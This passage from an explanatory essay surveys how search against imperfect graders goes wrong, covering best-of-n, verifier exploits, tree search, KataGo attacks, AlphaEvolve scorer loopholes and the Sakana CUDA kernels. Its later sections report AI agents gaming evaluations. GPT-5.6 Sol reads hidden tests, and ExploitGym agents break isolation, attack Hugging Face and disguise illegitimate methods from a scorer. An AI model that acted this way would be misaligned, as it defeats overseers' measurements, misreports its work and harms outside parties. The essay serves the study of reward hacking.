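Weaker models had lower ceilings because more of their passing programs were wrong. Many could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The effect came mostly from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which supports the view that weak graders cause it. By contrast, a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so search with one has no such ceiling. Brown and colleagues could therefore count every additional theorem with an accepted proof as a genuine success.

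Stroebl and colleagues did find curves that fall, but only after they penalized wrong programs, because a bug that reaches users can do more damage than a correct program saves in labor. They counted each correct program as a gain of 1, each wrong one as a loss of between 0 and 8, and the result as 0 if nothing passed. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models whose results they report at that setting, even though they treated computing power as free. When the loss was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

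The best number of attempts is small but above zero because the tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong. This wouldn't happen on a single task, where each accepted program has the same expected value, so if trying once is worthwhile, trying again after a failure is too.

In an invented example of the effect, four-fifths of the tasks are easy (p = 0.60, q = 0.02) and one-fifth are hard (p = 0.01, q = 0.04). A wrong program carries a penalty of 4.

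| Maximum attempts | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 73.7% | 4.7% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 79.0% | 9.0% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 81.4% | 18.5% | 0.07 |

Three attempts give the best value when the harm from bugs is counted. With more attempts, the share of correct programs keeps rising, but the share of wrong ones rises faster, so the value falls. A curve that counted only correct programs would level off instead of falling.

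The best number of attempts depends on the model and on how much harm a bug does. For the Code Llama models and one other family, wrong programs accumulated slowly, so it was best to make many more attempts when bugs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the families differed, and they give no evidence about how much harm bugs do in practice. People also wrote the tests used to accept or reject programs, whereas a coding system usually has to write its own, which may let more bugs through or reject correct programs.

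The wrong programs in this study were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, not attempts by the generators to beat the tests. Selection made them a growing problem by giving them more chances to pass.

### Newer reward models and easy questions

More recent work still finds cases where a reward model makes answers worse. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that best-of-n with a reward model sometimes does worse than a plain majority vote, and that the reward model can hurt performance on easy questions. An earlier version, *Rewarding Curse* (2025), also reports that reward models have trouble recognizing rare wrong answers. More of these answers appear as n grows, so failing to recognize them is the kind of error most likely to make accuracy decline at large n.

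Easy questions are a problem for best-of-n because they leave little room for improvement. If a generator is right nine times out of ten, a vote among its samples will almost always find the right answer. Best-of-n finds it only if no wrong solution gets the top score, and drawing more samples produces more wrong solutions.

Lightman and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern. They tested their graders on recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question.

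| Exam | Majority vote | Grader trained on final answers | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AMC competitions | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The grader trained on final answers did worse than the vote on all three exams where the vote was usually right, and much better on the hard competition questions. The process reward model did better than the vote on all four exams. Each exam had between 45 and 84 questions, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the results suggest that a better grader can remove the harm on easy questions.

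*From Curiosity to Caution*, another paper from 2026, claims that stronger reward models do not fully prevent accuracy from falling as n grows. The paper makes this claim to introduce its own remedy, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between graders. It is consistent with the mathematics, in which accuracy can still fall with a better grader.

### Verifiers tested on constructed inputs

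All of these experiments test a grader on what a generator writes. In two studies from 2025, researchers instead wrote bad answers themselves and checked whether verifiers that developers use in training would accept them. These verifiers' task is easier than that of the grader in best-of-n because they are given the correct answer and only have to judge whether a solution matches it.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first compared the accuracy of programs that apply fixed rules with that of language models that judge whether an answer matches the reference answer. More than 99% of the answers the rule-based programs accepted were correct, but the programs also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the generator had written them in an unexpected form. In best-of-n, rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one,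 since the system can draw another answer.

Language models were better than the rules at recognizing correct answers in unusual forms. On one difficult set of problems, they raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%. Fine-tuning a small verifier with 1.5 billion parameters then made it more accurate on a fixed test. Among difficult cases that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

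The more accurate verifier was also easier to exploit. When the team used it to train another model by reinforcement learning, the reward surged after about 450 rounds of training, while independent grading by GPT-4o showed that the answers were getting worse. The model had learned to write a single symbol or long gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

The original, untuned verifier had shown no such trouble in training. But when the researchers gave it answers constructed from these and similar tricks, it accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time and gibberish 21% of the time. They suspect that the model being trained was not strong enough to find these weaknesses. The clean training run was therefore little evidence that the verifier was sound.

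Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the same weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases that typically open a solution, which a judge with 72 billion parameters kept marking correct. They then tested many judges with ten responses that contained no solution, such as stock openings and single punctuation marks.

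On a set of questions from many subjects, the judge from the failed run accepted these responses 51% of the time on average, and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters accepted them 66% of the time. Stronger commercial judges did much better, with GPT-4o accepting 10% and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepting less than 1%, though they accepted them more often on some other questions. Using a larger judge didn't reliably help, and neither did asking the judge to reason first or taking a vote among several of its verdicts.

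The two studies disagree about at least one model, Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a large share of empty responses, whereas Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that it accepted fewer than 2% of comparable ones. The questions differed, and the prompts may also have mattered, because Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the prompt made the judge much harder to fool. A measured error rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and a small change to the prompt can bring a weakness back.

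Specific weaknesses can be easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 generated solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting verifiers accepted almost none of the ten empty responses and still agreed closely with human judgements. None of the ten had appeared in training, so the verifiers had learned more than a list of strings to reject. But the ten responses used the same general kind of trick as the training data, so the test doesn't show how the verifiers would handle a different kind.

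Huang, Zeng and colleagues found one verifier design that was harder to fool. A 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning accepted about 1% or less of the constructed answers in each of the main categories. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the accuracy of the model being trained did not collapse. This is encouraging evidence that graders can be robust without being perfect, although the verifier was tested only against a 7-billion-parameter model and a short list of known tricks.

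When solving problems, a generator seldom answers with just a punctuation mark, so best-of-n can rarely select one, and small gains on other problems could easily hide the few times it does. A flat or rising curve therefore shows that the generator rarely produces answers the grader overrates, but the grader may still have serious flaws. In both of the 2025 studies, these rare answers became the model's usual output only when it was trained against the verifier.

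## Tree search guided by learned scores

Best-of-n can select an exploit only if the base policy happens to write all of it in a single sample. Tree search weakens that protection because it can build a rare answer one step at a time, extending partial answers that the grader has already scored highly.

### Beam search, lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

The grader in this work is usually a process reward model, and a step is a line or short paragraph of a worked solution. Some of these graders predict whether the steps so far are correct. Others, often called value models, predict how likely the base policy is to reach the right answer from those steps.

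Beam search carries a fixed number of partial answers forward. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran it with a budget of N candidates and M continuations per survivor:

1. The base policy writes N candidate first steps.
2. The process reward model scores each one.
3. The system keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The base policy writes M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number of candidates back to N.
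5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, for at most 40 rounds.

With N = 16 and M = 4, four partial answers survive each round. At the end, the grader chooses among the finished answers.

Lookahead search changes only the scoring. The base policy continues each candidate for up to k more steps, and the grader's score at the end of that continuation becomes the candidate's score. The idea is that a line of reasoning is easier to judge once it has gone further. Each candidate requires up to k + 1 times as much generation.

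Monte Carlo tree search makes many passes through the tree and can return to branches it left earlier. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, describe a version in which each pass has four phases. The search first follows branches, favoring those with high average scores and, to some extent, those it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the explored tree, the base policy generates new next steps. The base policy then completes the answer, and the grader's score for the finished answer updates the average score of every step along the path.

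*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes best-first search, which always extends whichever unfinished answer in the tree has the highest score.

### How selection compounds

Even a small search can optimize strongly against its grader. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) uses beam search with four continuations of each surviving partial answer and at most 20 steps. In the simplest case, with one survivor per round, the base policy writes up to 80 short samples, about as much text as four complete answers.

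The n × p bound for best-of-n applies to each round separately. If the base policy would write a particular next step with probability p, the search keeps that step with probability at most 4p. These factors multiply over 20 rounds, so the search can make a particular answer up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times as likely. Best-of-4 generates the same amount of text but can make an answer at most 4 times as likely. Best-of-80 generates 20 times as much text and can make an answer at most 80 times as likely.

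The trillion is an upper bound, and typical values are far lower. The table shows how the search affects a 20-step exploit if each step always gets the top score and has the same probability p under the base policy. The search keeps such a step whenever it appears among the four continuations, which happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^4.

| Probability of each step | One draft from the base policy | Best-of-80 | Search with 80 short samples |
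|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | once in a million | once in 13,000 | 28% |
| 0.2 | once in 95 trillion | once in 1.2 trillion | once in 38,000 |
| 0.01 | once in 10^40 | once in 10^38 | once in 10^28 |

The increase is close to a trillion-fold only in the last row, where the exploit is still far too rare to matter. The danger is in the second row, where the increase is only about 290,000-fold but an exploit that best-of-80 would almost never return becomes a common result of the search.

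These figures assume that the grader gives the exploit higher scores at every step. If the exploit is instead a single bad line at the end of ordinary reasoning, the search can make that line at most four times as likely, and best-of-80 is more dangerous.

The same multiplication also helps correct answers, which is why people use tree search. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a target answer's probability may need to be raised by a factor of only 2 at each step, but by 2^H over a whole answer of H steps. With exact scores, selecting at each step can therefore take exponentially less computation than drawing complete answers until a good one appears.

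They also show how small errors build up. In their example, the base policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the aim is to produce strings without c in which a and b are equally common. The grader is exact except that it slightly overrates any partial string ending in a. Even a method that only samples in proportion to the scores drifts from the target as the strings get longer. Always keeping the top-scoring of four continuations would be much worse, because it would choose a about 80% of the time no matter how slight the overrating was.

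### An early lead that shrank

Snell and colleagues tested the methods on 500 MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 to write solutions with generation budgets of up to 256. For both best-of-n and beam search, they chose the final answer with a vote weighted by the grader's scores.

With small budgets, beam search was much more accurate than best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it was often less accurate. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget.

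The results depended on how hard the problems were. Snell and colleagues sorted them into five groups by how often the base policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. In the next two groups, beam search remained more accurate than best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

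Some of the solutions that the search favored ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. Both kinds could plausibly get a high score without solving the problem, because repeating earlier work adds no new mistakes and a very short solution has few places for a mistake to appear.

Snell and colleagues think this kind of exploitation explains both the diminishing returns and the poor results of lookahead, which they consider the most powerful of the three methods. But the evidence on lookahead is ambiguous, because looking three steps ahead on the same budget leaves only a quarter as many candidates, and that alone could make it less accurate.

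Snell's team had first tried a process reward model trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, and found it easy to exploit even with best-of-n. Lightman's own grader had held up much better. Snell's team suspected that their grader did worse because the labels described solutions by a GPT-4 model, and PaLM 2's solutions were too different. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise warns that process reward models trained on one model's answers often score another's inaccurately. A grader's robustness therefore depends partly on which model produces the answers it scores.

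### Newer comparisons

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar reversal in coverage, the measure that Brown and colleagues used for repeated sampling. They compared beam search guided by a process reward model with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. On GSM8K, beam search led by more than 20 percentage points with one finished answer per problem, but it had fallen behind by 16 answers and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 answers.

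The gap generally widened with difficulty, which seems to contradict the finding that beam search helps most on fairly hard problems. The different measures may explain the apparent contradiction. Repeated sampling makes 32 independent attempts at a hard problem, and coverage counts the problem as solved if any of them succeeds. A user who receives a single answer benefits from that success only if the grader picks it. The comparison also favored beam search in one respect, since the generator wrote eight candidates per surviving path at every step, while repeated sampling wrote each answer once.

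Cinquin and colleagues compared the final choices directly on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and a process reward model made for it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search with four survivors | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among eight | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
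| At least one of eight samples correct | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were too small to be statistically significant, even though the tree searches did more selection and generated considerably more text. The simplest search, which keeps one partial answer at a time, also did no better when it had 20 continuations to choose from instead of 6.

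*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, August 2026) shows that beam search doesn't always perform worse as the budget grows. Joo and Klabjan used two small generators and kept a quarter of the candidates at each step.

| Generator and problems | Best-of-16 | Beam search, budget 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam search, budget 64 |
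|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 63.4% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

Beam search gained more than best-of-n from the larger budget in three of the four rows, and its accuracy did not fall in any of them. Its accuracy might still have fallen at budgets above 64.

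The grader affects how much a wider search helps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four partial answers and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With the larger of two grader sizes, the grader trained with the paper's method had its clearest advantage in the wider searches, beating one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9 percentage points at 12 continuations. A grader trained on machine-assigned step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the width. This supports the view that weak graders are the problem, at least for searches of this size.

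### Good branches discarded, bad branches overrated

A guided search can fail by discarding good partial answers that the grader scored too low, or by keeping bad ones that it scored too high. The two errors often occur together because partial answers survive by rank, but only the second produces what Turner warned about, a bad answer that wins because of the grader's mistake. If the search discards every good partial answer, it may simply end with a wrong answer that doesn't score well.

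Yu and colleagues examined the problems that beam search failed to solve when a value model chose 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They tested whether a partial answer could still lead to the right result by having the generator complete it several times. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the generator had produced promising partial answers and the search had discarded them all. In the remaining failures, at some step the generator had produced none. We can't tell from these counts whether the value model scored the promising partial answers too low or the others too high.

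Early scores are a likely source of both errors. Cinquin and colleagues found that a process reward model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer when the reasoning was nearly complete, but only about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Beam search has to use the early scores and can't recover a branch it has dropped, whereas best-of-8 can use the last score. Among the tree searches, Monte Carlo tree search had the best average rank across the problem sets, and it used only scores for finished answers.

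Joo and Klabjan calculate how the risk accumulates if the grader's errors include random, bell-shaped noise. A search that keeps one partial answer goes wrong at a step if a hopeless candidate outscores every promising one. If the chance of this is 2% at each step, the search has a 33% chance of going wrong within 20 steps. Drawing more candidates has the same mixed effect as in best-of-n. Keeping several survivors reduces the risk, because the search then goes wrong only if hopeless candidates take every place.

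Their experiments suggest that a better grader was not needed to recover some of the lost accuracy. With Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64, a selection rule that also favored variety among the candidates it kept raised accuracy on MATH from 66.4% to 70.2%, using the same generator and process reward model.

The best evidence of overrated branches is still the filler and truncated solutions Snell and colleagues found. Cinquin and colleagues also report that tree search returned solutions with fewer steps than best-of-8, which is consistent with exploitation, although a short solution can be good. A more direct test would compare the grader's scores for the answers each method returns. Tree search would be overoptimizing if it returned less accurate answers with higher scores, but if those answers also scored lower, it would be failing to find good ones.

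### Why search works better in games

Game-playing programs have long combined tree search with learned scores, and in ordinary play more search makes them stronger. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. KataGo, a publicly available Go program trained in a similar way, does the same. The estimate serves as the grader, and Monte Carlo tree search looks for moves that lead to positions with high estimates.

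The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. KataGo trains by playing against itself and adjusts its estimates to match the results of finished games. If it overrates some kind of position, its search tends to steer towards such positions, and the resulting losses bring the estimate down. Search also corrects errors during play. When a move looks good only because the network has missed a capture, a search that goes deep enough will reach the position after the capture and lower its estimate of the move. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished games, where the rules decide the winner and no estimate is needed.

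*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) measured how far this correction goes by training programs to exploit KataGo's mistakes. One program got KataGo to pass too early and then passed too, ending the game with KataGo behind. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo examined just eight positions per move, though a version that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%. A little search probably helped so much because the final result was only one move away from the mistake.

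The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. When it searched about 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, it still lost 95.7% of its games. The original version, without the rule against passing, lost 72% of its games even when it searched ten million positions per move. To avoid the trap, the search presumably has to follow a long sequence of moves that the network does not rate as dangerous.

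Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack on a copy of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the program played without search and 65% when the program examined 800 positions per move. Search made both attacks less successful but did not stop either one.

These results lend some support to Turner's prediction that graders will stay vulnerable to opponents that look for their errors. The attackers lost to human amateurs, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack. However, the attackers could query KataGo's network freely and learned from many games against it, unlike a base policy that has never trained against its grader. In ordinary games, KataGo still plays at a superhuman level by combining search with the same flawed estimates.

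### Whether search meets a true check

When a process reward model guides the search for a written solution, the search usually has no equivalent of a Go game's final result, which the rules determine. Lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search let the grader score more complete text, which helps if the grader is more reliable on such text. But the search also uses the same kind of learned score to choose among finished answers. If that score overrates an answer, searching deeper won't correct the error and may make that answer easier to find.

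Older search methods avoid this problem by measuring the finished result. A route-finding program using best-first search can underestimate the length of an unfinished route without ending up with a bad one, because it adds up the actual distance before accepting any route. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that such methods can guarantee the best result when their estimates meet certain conditions. Search guided by learned scores for reasoning has no such guarantee.

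Some language-model systems have a true check, such as a proof checker, and evolutionary program search comes close by running its candidates and measuring the results. Exploring an overrated branch then wastes computing power, but the check eventually rejects it. A true check therefore prevents the failure that Turner warned about, but not the more ordinary failure of missing a good answer, because beam search can discard a good branch before it reaches the check.

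So whether a system has a check matters more to the dispute than whether it uses best-of-n or a tree. KataGo's search is far larger than any of the searches over written solutions described here, yet it usually improves play because the rules keep correcting the estimates. Turner's diamond-making agent has no comparable check. A simulation of its plan is only another grader, and the real number of diamonds is known only after the agent carries out the plan.

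## Search systems in use, and generators that know about their scorer

Evolutionary program search runs each candidate and measures the result, so its grader is usually stricter than a reward model scoring a written answer. But people write the measurement code, and a bug in that code is a grading error. The teams behind two such systems have reported what happened when their searches ran into such bugs. Newer evidence comes from tests of AI agents that reasoned about how a scorer would judge them, which the base policy in plain best-of-n doesn't do. None of these cases is a controlled experiment that holds the generator fixed and raises n, so they are better evidence that a failure occurs than of when it begins.

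### How evolutionary program search works

The simplest version of the idea is hill climbing. To find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops, a program can start from a random network, add or remove one link at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. A system called FunSearch applied this idea to programs that generate such objects. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it produced one of the first results on open problems by a system driven by a language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied its successor, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve works in a loop:

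1. The user writes a scorer, which runs a candidate program and returns a number, and supplies a few simple programs to start from.
2. A language model receives some of the better-scoring programs, along with the user's advice, and writes modified versions.
3. The scorer runs each new version.
4. The versions with the highest scores become the starting material for the next round.

In the mode the team used most, each candidate is a search program. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and that object's score becomes the program's score. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects. A run typically takes thousands of calls, so it may consider billions of objects, compared with 64 answers in best-of-64.

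Exploits also last longer in this kind of search than in best-of-n, where an exploit has to turn up again for every question. A program that triggers a scoring error gets a high score, so the language model is given it as an example for later versions, and those versions can make the error larger. If each call had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing an exploit, a run of 5,000 calls would have a 39% chance of finding at least one, and the search would then build on it.

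### Loopholes in the mathematics scorers

Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some of their scorers tested a condition only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

The team ran into this on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. For each shift between 0 and 1, one multiplies the function by its shifted copy and measures the area under the product. The score is the smallest of these areas divided by the square of the area under the original function. Mathematicians already knew of a function that scores about 0.37 and had proved that none can score above 0.411.

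The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the areas numerically. The search always ended with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimation method and got impossibly high scores. To see how such an error can arise, suppose a scorer estimates the area under a function between 0 and 1 from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that has height 1 within 0.0001 of each point, and 0 elsewhere, has an area of about 0.2, but the scorer would estimate it as 1.

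If they tried the problem again, Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions of limited height with steps of a fixed width. Such a function is flat between known points, so a scorer can calculate the areas exactly. This remedy restricts the candidates instead of making the grader more sophisticated. The allowed functions are also an answer to Shah's question about what a safe subset of plans would be, but the subset can be described here only because the problem is narrow.

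For other problems, the team made the scorer stricter. In one case, they compared a fast scorer they describe as leaky, which used rounded arithmetic, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. In another, the scorer checked a polynomial at a limited number of points on a circle, and the team rechecked the finished results at more points.

Despite these problems, AlphaEvolve made real discoveries. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems and matched them on 36, leaving eight where it fell short. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The scorer added up the overlaps between spheres. The researchers needed the total to be below about 10^−20 to prove that an exact arrangement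 existed close to the approximate one.

AlphaEvolve found a construction for a problem about sets of points in finite spaces. A second AI system proved that the construction worked, and a third turned the argument into a formal proof that a proof checker could verify. Other people can check results like these without trusting the search that produced them.

Reliable scoring also helped the researchers find their own mistake. They thought they knew the exact boundary of a region and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out everything beyond the boundary. The search couldn't rule out all of it, and the researchers realized they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They proposed corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. A leaky scorer might have accepted polynomials that appeared to confirm the original mistake.

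Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "figured out a way to cheat", which describes the outcome rather than a motive. The language model wrote variations on programs that had scored well, and the selection step kept the highest-scoring ones. Like best-of-n, this process can find an exploit even if no part of it is looking for one.

### The CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolved faster versions of common machine-learning operations. It rewrote them as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. According to Import AI (2025), the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but some of the kernels turned out to be bogus.

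A reader who tested the kernels discovered the problem. In a statement reproduced on the page *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana AI acknowledged that evolutionary search with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The trade-press report *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) adds that outside analysis failed to verify the claimed speed-ups. A later part of the statement, quoted in Bizety's *Cool Startup*, describes changes to the code that evaluated and timed the kernels.

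A grader for this task has to reject kernels that give wrong results and then reward the rest for speed. Even rare errors in the correctness check are dangerous, because a kernel that skips the calculation can be faster than any kernel that does it. Suppose correct kernels run at most three times as fast as the original program, while an empty one runs 50 times as fast. A check that passes only one wrong kernel in 10,000 would do very well in a test, but if the search finds an empty kernel that passes, that kernel will get the highest score.

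The flaw was also harder to notice than the one in the overlap problem, where a score above 0.411 contradicts a proof. A hundredfold speed-up is only surprising, and this error reached publication.

### A model whose cheating upset its measurement

We can't learn much from either system about a generator that deliberately tries to manipulate its grader. Gao and colleagues doubted that their 2022 models were capable of adversarial strategies, and newer models provide better evidence.

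METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

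METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using methods the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how one counts the cheating attempts.

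| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as working it out. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Other evidence led METR to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

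METR measured how consistently the model passed, without using best-of-n selection, and the model still cheated often enough to make the measurement unreliable.

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, so this generator took some account of how it was being tested. Such behavior predates GPT-5.6 Sol. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes earlier findings that OpenAI's o3 often solved research-engineering tasks by exploiting the evaluation environment. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, but METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

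### Agents that tried to understand their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR and a scientist from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the scorer worked, and less by an interest in stealing answers.

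The evidence about motives comes mostly from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Other AI agents labelled the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining, and an attacker could have several. They labelled 97 attackers as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. When they had to choose a main motive for each attacker, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

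These figures are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it was unreliable and too readily adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. The agents had found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by the wrong method, so they put a lot of effort into making their work look legitimate.

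As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. They were trying to fool a grader they had imagined. Evaluation-child also relies on a mental model of his mother's judgement, but his is accurate.

The agents' behavior looks more like what Turner warned about than anything in the best-of-n experiments does, because they chose actions for their expected effect on a score. But some of them also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this, unless it had already given up on succeeding.

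Some agents had given up. One agreed to end its run early after others urged it to, although it had a large budget left, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to nothing. Another cancelled an experiment because the experiment might make it fail its own task. Other agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores and wrote that they wanted to help their peers. A researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

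### How often such behavior occurs

These cases show that capable generators do exploit graders, including some that are programs rather than learned models. They don't show how often this happens in general. Georgiev and colleagues report no count of loopholes, and METR believes the cheating it sees also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

The rate of this behavior also depends on the choice of tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark for it, found much higher rates on ambiguous problems, where the tests either accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several that fitted the instructions or contradicted the instructions. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym also made exploits unusually attractive. About 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands joined the exchange of messages, but once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active there took part.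 Neither proportion shows how an agent would behave on a task it could solve.

A better estimate would need a separate measure of quality that the agent can't see. For example, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares agents' performance on the tasks they work on with their performance on tasks kept back from them, across thousands of runs. Even then, researchers can count only the exploits they detect. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

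### From behavior to motive

Turner's definition depends on what an agent is ultimately trying to do, and agents with different aims can behave similarly. An agent might want a high score for its own sake, or it might want to finish its task and treat the scorer as an obstacle. One of the investigators wrote a post for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader of the post suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do that.

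A third possibility is that the model exploits tests out of habit, without any desire for high scores. If exploiting tests earned rewards during training, the model may have learned to look for a weakness in the tests whenever it gets stuck. This fits Turner's view of training, in which rewards can produce a habit without a desire for the reward, as with the mother's M&Ms.

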